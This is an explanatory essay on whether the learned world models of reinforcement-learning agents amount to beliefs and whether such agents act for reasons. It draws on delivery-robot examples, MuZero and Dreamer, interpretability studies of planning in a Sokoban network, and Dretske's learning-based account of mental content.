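# Do the world models of learning agents count as beliefs, and can such agents act for reasons?

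## Learning agents, beliefs and reasons: the basic concepts

Some artificial agents learn from experience how their environment behaves and use what they have learned to choose actions. The learned part is a *world model*, an internal predictor of how the environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. Two old questions about minds apply to such agents: whether the states of a world model are beliefs, and whether an agent that uses one to choose its actions acts for reasons.

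A delivery robot is at a junction in an office building, and the short way to the mail room is to the left. Over some weeks it has learned that when a cleaning trolley is parked by the lift, the left corridor is usually blocked. Today the trolley is there, so the robot's world model predicts that the left corridor is blocked, and the robot turns right. An observer might say that the robot turned because it thinks the corridor is blocked. Does the robot believe that? And is the blocked corridor *its reason* for turning right, or does the observer's remark only describe what caused the turn?

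### The terms of reinforcement learning

Robots like this one usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical score. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) looked for definitions that psychologists, economists and engineers could share. In his definitions, an *agent* receives *observations*, which may give only partial information about the world, and takes *actions*. At every step it also receives a *reward*, a single number, and its goal is to maximize the sum of these rewards. The delivery robot might get 50 points for handing over the mail and lose one point for every second on the way.

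The word *state* has two uses. The state of the environment is how things actually are, including what the agent can't currently observe. The agent has no direct access to this state, but keeps a running summary of what it has observed and done. Sutton calls this summary the "subjective state" because it is relative to the agent's own observations and may not match the inner workings of the world. The summary can be very crude. In programs that play Atari games, it may consist of only the last four video frames and the latest action.

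A *policy* is a rule that maps the agent's summary to an action. A *value function* maps the same summary to an estimate of the total reward still to come. Value differs from immediate reward. The robot loses one point in its first second whichever way it turns, so the immediate reward is the same. But suppose the right-hand route takes 30 seconds and the left-hand route takes 20 when it is clear. If the left-hand corridor is blocked, the robot wastes 15 seconds there before taking the right-hand route. Turning right then has a value of 20, while turning left has a value of 30 if the corridor is clear and 5 if it is blocked.

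The last component in Sutton's scheme is a *transition model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. This is roughly what people mean by a world model, although Sutton thinks that name overstates its role, because much of an agent's model lies in how it summarises its observations. People use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators and video generators, and notes that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. The robot's case needs only the narrow sense, a learned predictor of how the environment changes.

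A *model-based* agent uses such a predictor, either to compare actions at the moment of choice (forward search) or to train its policy beforehand. A *model-free* agent, as Zhu explains, learns its policy or value function directly from experience, without building an explicit predictor. A second robot, this one model-free, would also turn right at the same junction, because right turns made with the trolley in view had led to higher totals than left turns, and training had raised its score for turning right in that situation. The watcher in the doorway could not have told the two robots apart that morning, but the model-free one contains no explicit prediction about the corridor, only a low score for going left.

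### Two senses of "belief"

Philosophers use "belief" in a quite ordinary sense. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the standard classification of belief as a *propositional attitude*, which is a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is whatever a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Different people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. The caretaker may hope that the left corridor is blocked, the person waiting for the mail may fear it, and the robot, perhaps, believes it. Believing something doesn't require dwelling on it, since people believe that they have heads and hardly ever think about it. The robot's lack of anything like pondering therefore doesn't by itself show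 that it has no beliefs.

Two features usually distinguish belief from other attitudes. One is its direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the desirer wants it. If the left corridor turns out to be clear, the belief that it is blocked was mistaken and should be given up. If the mail has not arrived, wanting it to arrive is not a mistake, and the mail has to arrive for the desire to be satisfied.

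The other mark of belief is that it guides action, but only together with desire. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think that umbrellas keep water off and would rather not get wet. The robot's prediction works similarly. It leads to a right turn because the robot is rewarded for quick delivery, and a robot with the same prediction that was rewarded for inspecting obstructions would go left. Philosophers disagree about what else a belief needs and whether its inner structure matters, but almost any theory has to account for these two features.

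Engineers use the narrower term *belief state* for a probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Zhu gives the standard two-step method for keeping it up to date. Suppose that a minute ago the robot's belief state put the chance of a blocked left corridor at 0.25. The prediction step applies the transition model. If blocked corridors stay blocked nine times in ten and clear ones become blocked one time in ten, the chance is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The update step then takes in the new observation, that the trolley is by the lift. If the trolley stands there 80% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear, Bayes's rule gives a new probability of (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77.

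The robot's belief state resembles a belief that the corridor is blocked, since it concerns how things are, changes with evidence, and affects what the robot does. But the robot can act well without taking it to be true that the corridor is blocked. With the values above, turning left is worth 30 − 25*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of a blockage, and turning right is worth 20, so right is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.4. At *p* = 0.45, the robot would turn right even though its belief state made it more likely than not that the left corridor was clear, and nobody would want to say that it believed the corridor was blocked.

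A second difference is where the learned knowledge is located. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a pizza delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination, and says in ordinary English that the drone has false beliefs. The paper later formally defines an agent's belief as a distribution over the hidden state, separate from its world model. The world model consists of the rules for how states produce observations and how actions change states, and it stays fixed while the belief changes. When Levine returns to the drone, the bad map is treated as part of the world model. The mathematics is sound, and Levine points out that an agent unsure of the rules can include that uncertainty in the hidden state. Still, what Levine first calls a false belief is not part of the drone's "belief" under the formal definition, and neither is what the delivery robot has learned about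 trolleys.

Goals as well as beliefs can be probability distributions, so being a probability does not make a state a belief. Active inference, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, represents goals this way and treats both perceiving and acting as ways of reducing quantities built from surprise. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold then counts as surprising, so the creature puts on a coat. This distribution functions as a desire, and its role in the agent distinguishes it from a belief, since both have the same mathematical form.

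A newer usage of "belief" is even further from both of these. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses "belief line" for text that a language-model agent produces during a task, which the experimenters can compare with its final answer. When an agent had enough evidence and still answered wrongly, the belief line excluded the true answer in 71 to 97% of cases, while the answer contradicted a correct belief line at most once per model. These results help show where such agents go wrong, but they concern agreement between two pieces of output, and one can accept them all without holding that the model regards anything as true.

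In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage that the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he calls this "merely begging the question" and recommends naming the program's main loop "G0034" instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does the thing in question. Renaming the robot's belief state "G0034" would not change how the robot drives, nor would it stop the state from being a belief if it was one. The word "reason" needs the same care. Sutton thinks it fair to describe trying out actions in a transition model as "planning" or even "reason", but this leaves open whether the agent has reasons in the philosophical sense.

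Some researchers take up McDermott's challenge. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that an agent's probabilities for hidden states are belief-like because they aim to represent reality, that its built-in preferences over observations are desire-like because they aim to change it, and that the two together select the action. They rightly argue from the roles these states play, and they appeal to the two marks above, but it remains open whether those marks suffice. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that active inference has no term for desire at the mathematical level. They see no contradiction with everyday psychology in this, but it does mean that nobody can establish the correspondence between the two from the mathematics alone.

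### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" is at least as ambiguous. Ben leaves a party at half past ten because, as he thinks, the last train goes at eleven. He has misread the timetable, and the last train goes at midnight. Meanwhile, his babysitter has fallen ill and can't reach him.

The babysitter's illness is a *normative reason* for Ben to go home, because it counts in favour of his going even though he doesn't know about it. Philosophers who tie normative reasons to what a person could know would dispute this. Ben's *motivating reason*, the consideration in the light of which he leaves, is that the last train goes at eleven. This is false, so some writers would call it only an apparent reason. His misreading of the timetable is an *explanatory reason*. It helps to explain why he left, but it did not figure in his thinking and doesn't count in favour of leaving.

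The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. It also draws one that matters for robots, between what motivates Othello (Desdemona's supposed infidelity) and what explains the killing (the fact that he believes in it). Likewise, Ben is thinking about trains on his way to the door, not about his own mind. Philosophers once commonly held that motivating reasons are mental states, but this is now a minority view.

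If a rock falls from a cliff because frost widened a crack, its fall has only an explanatory reason. Nothing counts in favour of its falling, and the rock does not fall in the light of any consideration. On the usual view, normative reasons apply only to agents, but Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. If so, a normative reason for a thing to do something is no evidence that the thing is an agent, let alone that it responds to the reason as a person would.

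In the junction example, the robot plainly has an explanatory reason for its turn. We can say "It turned right because its model predicted a blockage" without committing ourselves to anything more. If the corridor really is blocked, there may also be a normative reason to turn right, either for the robot or for the people who sent it. Whether the robot has a motivating reason is contested. If it does, that reason is presumably *that the left corridor is blocked*, a consideration about the building, rather than the fact that the robot's model predicted a blockage.

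Philosophers disagree over whether any artificial system has motivating reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model for forward search can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that black-box machine learning models meet the conditions for motivating reasons on either of the main accounts of such reasons, and recommends explaining their outputs causally instead. The two papers discuss somewhat different systems, since Graff criticises explaining a model's classifications as if it had reasons for them, while Butlin's claim concerns agents that search through possible futures.

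### Beliefs without reasons, and reasons without beliefs

The two questions are linked, though one answer may not settle both. On a common view, an agent can act for the reason that the corridor is blocked only if it believes that the corridor is blocked. Some philosophers go further and require that the agent know this. Anyone who accepts the common view and denies that the robot has beliefs must also deny that it acts for reasons of this kind.

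An agent could have beliefs throughout its working life without ever acting for the reasons they supply. Suppose engineers give the model-free robot an excellent world model but use it only to write a log for the maintenance staff, while the old policy still steers. Suppose too, for the sake of argument, that the model's states are beliefs, which the robot could use in planning if someone connected them. The robot then believes that the left corridor is blocked and turns right, but it does not turn right for that reason, because the belief plays no part in the turn.

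An animal might have beliefs without being able to act for reasons. Many philosophers hold that non-human animals cannot act for reasons because doing so takes thought too complex for them. Niederl, who argues against this view, names Donald Davidson, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman among those who hold it. Someone could accept this view and still think that a dog believes there is food in the bowl. Davidson would have disagreed, since he thought that attitudes such as belief require language, but that is a further claim about belief and needs its own argument.

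Reasons without beliefs are harder to make sense of, though some views allow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a challenge from simple organisms, some of which seem to be genuine agents without having any mental representations. This doesn't show that they act for reasons, because there may be basic kinds of agency in which reasons play no part. Intention offers a more direct route. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends the view that model-free agents can have intent, even though the everyday idea of intent suggests planning and a causal model of the world. Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe both claimed in their early work that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. If both views are right, the second robot, which has only scores for turning left and right, could turn right for a reason while having no world model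 whose states might be beliefs. One can resist this conclusion by denying that every intentional action is done for a reason, or by counting the scores as beliefs of a sort about which turn will bring more reward. Butlin's proposal is less affected by this dispute because it requires a model and a forward search, and a reader could accept it without deciding whether such agents have beliefs.

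## How a learned world model produces a choice

Butlin's proposal depends on how an agent uses its world model when it chooses an action, and agents differ widely in this. Some run the model hundreds of times before a single move, while others use it mainly in training and then act without looking ahead.

### From observation to action

In a hypothetical example, a robot with a nearly empty battery is at a fork in a corridor. The left passage leads to a fast charger worth 10 points, but a door in that passage is sometimes closed. The robot found it open on 9 of its 10 past tries. If the robot goes left and finds the door closed, it gets nothing. The right passage is always open and leads to a slow charger worth 6 points.

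The robot starts from an observation, such as a camera image and a battery reading, and uses it to update its estimate of the current state, *s*. Here the estimate is that the robot is at the fork with a low battery. In harder cases the estimate might be a belief state.

The robot then predicts what each action would lead to. Its *transition model*, written P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each possible next state *s′* if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The simplest way to learn these probabilities is to count outcomes. If nine of ten left turns ended at the fast charger and one ended at a closed door, the model gives those outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A right turn ends at the slow charger with probability 1. A *reward model*, written R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), predicts the reward for each step, which is 10 for the fast charger, 0 for the closed door and 6 for the slow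 charger.

To compare the two actions, the robot multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results:

Expected value of *a* = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), summed over all possible next states *s′*

Going left is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and going right is worth 1 × 6 = 6. The robot picks the action with the higher value, so it goes left. Before choosing, it also calculates a value for the passage it doesn't take.

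According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), rational planning should use the full belief distribution, not only the most likely course of events. The delivery robot, planning this way, would turn right if there were a 45% chance that the left corridor was blocked, even though it was probably clear. A robot that considered only the most likely case would go left.

What the charging robot has learned need not be in its belief state, as with Levine's drone. The calculation above treats the door as a matter of chance, so the 0.9 is part of the transition model. Another design could treat the door as a hidden part of the present state. The 0.9 would then be in the belief state, and a left turn would still have a value of 9.

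Most tasks take more than one step. The usual method is to replace R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) in the formula with R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*), where V is the value function and γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot facing the closed door could go back and use the slow charger, with a penalty of 2 points. The closed door would then be worth 4 instead of 0, and without discounting a left turn would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. To calculate the 4, the robot has to predict a second step from a state it has only predicted. With four actions available at every step, there are more than a million ten-step sequences, so an agent that looks far ahead can examine only some of them.

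### Search at the moment of choice

The best-known agent that searches with a learned model is MuZero, a DeepMind program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three learned functions. A *representation function* turns past observations, such as recent positions on a Go board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that need not correspond to the board in any obvious way. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A *prediction function* estimates a hidden state's value and assigns a probability to each possible next action.

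MuZero uses these functions in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows a line of hypothetical moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. The prediction function estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to revise the scores of the moves that led there. Later simulations more often try moves that have scored well or that the prediction function rates as promising. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, then picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. MuZero therefore compares moves gradually during the search, through these counts, whereas the robot calculated two totals and then compared them.

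MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi, even though MuZero started without them. Its learned model also worked in much deeper searches than those used in training. In Go, with ten seconds per move instead of about a tenth of a second, MuZero played as well as a search that used a perfect model.

In Atari games, a trained MuZero's moves seem to depend little on search. More simulations improved its scores only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. With one simulation, MuZero picks its action from the learned move probabilities alone, and it still performed well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training these probabilities already reflected the benefits of search, which is plausible, since training pushes them towards the results of earlier searches. For Ms. Pac-Man, they also trained a version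 by a model-free method and ran it without search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search therefore seems to have mattered a good deal while MuZero was learning, even in games where it made little difference afterwards.

Agents that choose continuous actions, such as steering, commonly use *model predictive control*. The agent generates many candidate sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It might score a sequence by how close the predicted end state comes to a goal. As Zhu explains, the agent typically carries out only the first action of the best sequence, takes a new observation and plans again, so that errors in the model have less time to build up.

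This kind of planning is used today, and researchers are working to reduce the computation it requires. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner called RP1 that starts with one plan, runs it through the world model and improves it with a learned rule. In three domains, RP1 did at least as well as the strongest existing planners. It needed 9 runs of the world model per decision, while the strongest competing method needed 9,000.

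A good model doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the search also has to generate the right actions. *IMWM* (2026) reports an experiment that separated the two by replacing a planner's learned predictor with the true dynamics of the environment and leaving the search unchanged. The search could still limit the planner, because with a limited number of tries it might never find a sequence of actions that reached the goal. If the charging robot's search never generated a left turn, the robot would go right even with a perfectly accurate model of the door.

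### Training a policy on imagined experience

The Dreamer agents learn to choose actions by practising in their world model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which has a world model and two other networks. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the world model starts from a situation the agent has actually encountered and generates a short imagined future, in which the actor chooses each action and the model predicts the next state and the reward. "Imagined" is the engineers' word for a simulated sequence, and it implies nothing about experience. Each sequence covers 16 steps, and the critic's estimate is used for the reward after that. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose the actions that led to high total reward.

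When the agent acts in the real environment, it draws its action from the actor "without lookahead", meaning that it does not compare predicted futures at that point. With the same settings for every task, Dreamer beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

A charging robot of this type might go through a thousand imagined left turns in training. The door would be open in about 900 of them, so left turns would earn about 9 on average and right turns 6, and the actor would come to favour left. At the fork, the actor would then output "left". The robot would move as the searching robot does, but without multiplying 0.9 by 10 or working out any value for going right. If the fast charger lost its value, the actor would keep choosing left until further training changed it.

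A Dreamer agent still uses part of its world model after training. The actor's input is the model's summary of the situation, which combines the encoded observation with a memory of earlier states and actions. The part of the model that produces this summary runs at every step, while the part that predicts the results of possible actions has no influence on the choice. Sutton's point that much of an agent's model lies in how it summarises its observations applies here. If the summary registers that the door is closed, this can affect what the actor does, even though the agent doesn't predict what would happen if it went left.

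In other systems, the trained policy may not use the world model at all. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that such a policy can still retain regularities and biases from its imagined experience. If the model had wrongly treated the door as always open, the policy would have practised on left turns worth 10. Deleting the model after training would not remove the effect of that mistake on the policy.

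Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, whose policy learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game. The world model first learned to predict what would happen in 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The system then learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 different tasks, and the policy improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. Getting a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone.

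Dreamer 4's design bears on the difference between belief and desire because a change of task can change what the agent does without changing what the model predicts a given action will lead to. The same network predicts the game and chooses the actions, but information about the current task reaches the part that selects actions and cannot flow back into the part that predicts what happens next. The designers did this so that only actions could directly influence the predictions.

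Both ways of using a model are current in 2026. A survey of the field, *World Models* (2026), divides planning methods into those that use imagined outcomes to train a policy and those that search for good actions at decision time. In robotics, where physical trials are slow and costly, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes learned models used both as simulators for training a policy and as evaluators that score possible actions before the robot moves. *DreamerNav*, a paper on indoor robot navigation, names TD-MPC2 and the third version of Dreamer as two leading approaches, but only TD-MPC2 plans when it acts. We therefore can't infer from the fact that a robot has a world model that it compared its options before it moved.

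### World models with no agent attached

Some world models don't choose anything. A video model, for example, may predict the next frames of a film from the frames so far without being connected to anything that acts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* distinguishes a *simulator* from a *planner*, and a system can be a simulator without being a planner. A simulator represents how interventions change states, while a planner compares possible futures and selects actions for a task.

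Many video models can't predict what a particular action would lead to. As Zhu explains, a model trained on film without a record of the actions averages over whatever behaviour the film shows. Suppose an overhead camera has recorded many robots at the fork, that 80% of them went left, and that the door was open for 90% of those. A model trained on the film would give a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 that the next robot will end up at the fast charger. That is a good forecast, but a robot choosing a passage needs the probability of reaching the charger *if it goes left*, which is 0.9 and can't be worked out from the forecast alone.

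Engineers can still get actions out of such a model. One method, which Zhu describes, adds an *inverse dynamics model*, a second predictor that infers what action would lead from one situation to the next. The video model might generate a film of the robot arriving at the fast charger, and the inverse model would then output "left". This method derives an action from a predicted future, but again it computes no value for the right-hand passage. It can also fail because the video model may predict a future that no available action can bring about.

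A world model may need little extra data to learn to take actions into account. Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4's world model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. It was 85% as accurate as a model given all the actions on one measure of image similarity, and just as accurate on another.

People can also play inside Dreamer 4's world model, using a mouse and keyboard while the model generates what they see. One player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The player completed 5 in the best of the earlier models, which often added large structures the player had never built. Here the human makes all the choices and the model generates the consequences. With the policy attached, the model becomes part of an artificial agent. If the model's states are beliefs in one case and not in the other, the difference must lie in what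 they are connected to, because the model itself is the same.

Whether a model is good also depends on its use. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) observes that a model meant only for prediction may mainly need to produce realistic images, while a model meant for planning has to respond correctly to different actions and stay accurate over many steps. A model could produce a flawless video of the corridor and still not help the agent choose at the fork. *Towards Safe World Models* describes models used to test agents, which simulate how candidate policies would behave and rank those policies without issuing any actions.

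### Planning inside a model-free network

Agents trained without a world model may develop something like one. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid to get each one onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. They gave it no transition model or search procedure. The network goes through several rounds of internal computation before each move, and its internal state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 84% for an agent with forward simulation built in.

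The network also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. Guez and colleagues deliberately measured planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. However, a large stock of learned rules of thumb could also produce planner-like behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They required that a planner form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

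To look for plans, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board as input, so they were probably detecting predictions the network had already made rather than computing the moves themselves.

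Together, the readings for all the squares looked like plans, with connected routes leading from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. This suggests some form of evaluation, although this part of the evidence is a set of selected examples. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the readings predicted its later actions better.

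A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the plans would change what the agent did. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route, then rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity on squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the agent walked the long route in 90.1 to 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56.2 to 80.6%.

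As a control, the researchers added random patterns of similar strength. On average, these produced the long walk in 27.8 to 33.7% of cases and the long push in 4.1 to 31.5%, though the results varied greatly from one random pattern to another. The gap between the control and the original intervention is still wide, which is good evidence that the readings correspond to something that guides the agent's moves.

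These levels were specially made and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed a box's planned direction, its movement changed as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

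The same researchers distinguished having a plan from *search*, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found strong evidence of a plan but none of this kind of search. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan with any probe, and the benefit of extra thinking time wasn't greatest on the levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine the most positions. They had low confidence in the negative conclusion because the network might search in a way their methods would miss.

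Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the network's weights. They found that certain parts of the internal state, which they call *path channels*, each stand for movement in one direction. If a channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box there will go right. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The weights that link the path channels extend a route one square at a time in the correct direction, so they contain part of a transition model. At walls the activity becomes negative, and the same weights carry this negative signal back along the route, erasing the route and leaving room for another. When the researchers strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved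 a 40-by-40 level, although it had been trained on 10-by-10 boards.

They also found that when two routes were equally good, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. This competition is closer to search than what the earlier study found, but it differs from the charging robot's comparison of 9 with 6. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move in Sokoban, and the strength of a route doesn't reflect this loss. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and by exploiting this the researchers could get the agent to take the longer of two routes. The network thus chooses between possible futures, usually favouring the one that loses fewer points, without separately estimating the loss from each.

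Whether this amounts to forward search depends on how strictly one defines the term. The network predicts where boxes will go, drops routes that can't work and lets the remaining ones compete before it moves. If forward search requires a separate model that returns an outcome for any given action, the network doesn't qualify. If it only requires that predicted consequences determine which option is chosen, there is a good case that the network qualifies, and a better case than for a Dreamer agent, which has an explicit world model but doesn't use it to look ahead when it acts. The label "model-free" describes how engineers trained a network and doesn't reliably indicate what the network contains.

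In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) provide some independent support for these findings. They gave AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. The agents had no internet access and no information about what Bush and colleagues had found. The experimenters had divided that earlier paper into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered 8.33 of them on average. They did best with the probes and less well with the interventions, and they missed that the network plans from both ends. The result suggests that the plans are easy enough to find without already knowing where they are, though it is not a full replication, because Chung worked on both papers and the agents received the experimental set-up ready-made.

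The results may not carry over to other agents. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours, and the network's internal layout matches the board, which makes it unusually easy to build a route square by square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The question matters because many systems in use in 2026 have no separate world model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses the term *implicit world model* for predictive knowledge that is spread through a large network and can't be run as a separate function. Zhu suggests that language models may acquire such knowledge from predicting text, and describes robot policies that learn to act directly from human demonstrations.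 To find out whether such systems compare possible futures when they choose, researchers would have to repeat the kind of work done on Sokoban with networks far larger than the Sokoban one, which has 1.29 million parameters.

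## When an internal state represents the world

When researchers altered the activity that their probes had identified as a planned route, the Sokoban agent usually took a different route. It is natural to say that this activity was about the route. A belief also has to be about something. The belief that the left corridor is blocked is about a particular corridor, and its *content* is what has to be the case for the belief to be true. If nothing inside the delivery robot has content, the robot has no beliefs, even if it delivers the mail well.

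### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a pattern of activity in the robot's network, R, usually appears when the left corridor is blocked. R might represent a blockage because blockages cause it. The simplest version of this idea, on which a state represents whatever always causes it, cannot account for beliefs, because beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox can cause her state, the theory implies that its content is "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Any other apparent mistake would widen the content in the same way, so the state could never be false.

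Correlation is also too common to be enough for representation. R may correlate with a blocked corridor, a trolley by the lift, a yellow patch in the camera image and the start of the cleaners' shift, and it can't plausibly represent all of these. The robot's motors may also run warmer on days when the corridor is blocked, because the robot drives further, but a warm motor doesn't represent the corridor.

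### Content through learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to use learning to explain how a state that correlates with something can come to represent it, most fully in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). In his terms, a state *indicates* that the corridor is blocked if, under normal background conditions, the state occurs only when the corridor is blocked. By this definition, a state can't indicate that the corridor is blocked when it isn't. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to indicate it, just as a damaged heart can fail to pump blood even though pumping blood is its function. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

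Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets this out as three conditions, which Dretske also uses to say what an action is:

- Internal states of a certain type correlate with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in one of these states.
- It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some and finds them good to eat. After a while, the visual state causes it to peck. This connection forms because the state occurs with red pellets. If it had occurred with grey pebbles instead, pecking would have brought no reward. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and he is willing to say that the bird "believes" they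 are in front of it. If somebody then drops a red bead into the cage, the bird may enter the same state and peck at the bead. This is an error, because the state acquired its function by indicating pellets.

The robot's R meets the conditions if trial and error linked it to right turns because R correlated with blocked corridors. But Dretske doesn't require a world model, so the model-free robot and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, can meet them too. Butlin points out that some pattern in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and that training makes this pattern cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet would then count as an agent. One can share this objection and still accept that the pattern represents pandas, so the conditions may be adequate for content even if they are too weak for agency.

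Other critics think the conditions are too strict. Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Engineers could, for example, have programmed a robot to turn right whenever R occurred. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by citing their reasons, although they have no history of learning. Copying a trained network into a new robot creates a similar case, and it would be strange to say that only the original robot's states had content. Dretske's defenders could reply that a copy inherits its functions, much as a newly formed heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did.

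A more serious objection from Ludwig is that beliefs aren't tied to particular behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plan revenge, depending on what else they believe and want. Dretske's account explains why a state causes the movement that learning connected it to, but not why the same state later causes a different one. Ludwig considers a revised version, in which learning gives a state a general role in producing behaviour, but he doubts that reinforcement could do this.

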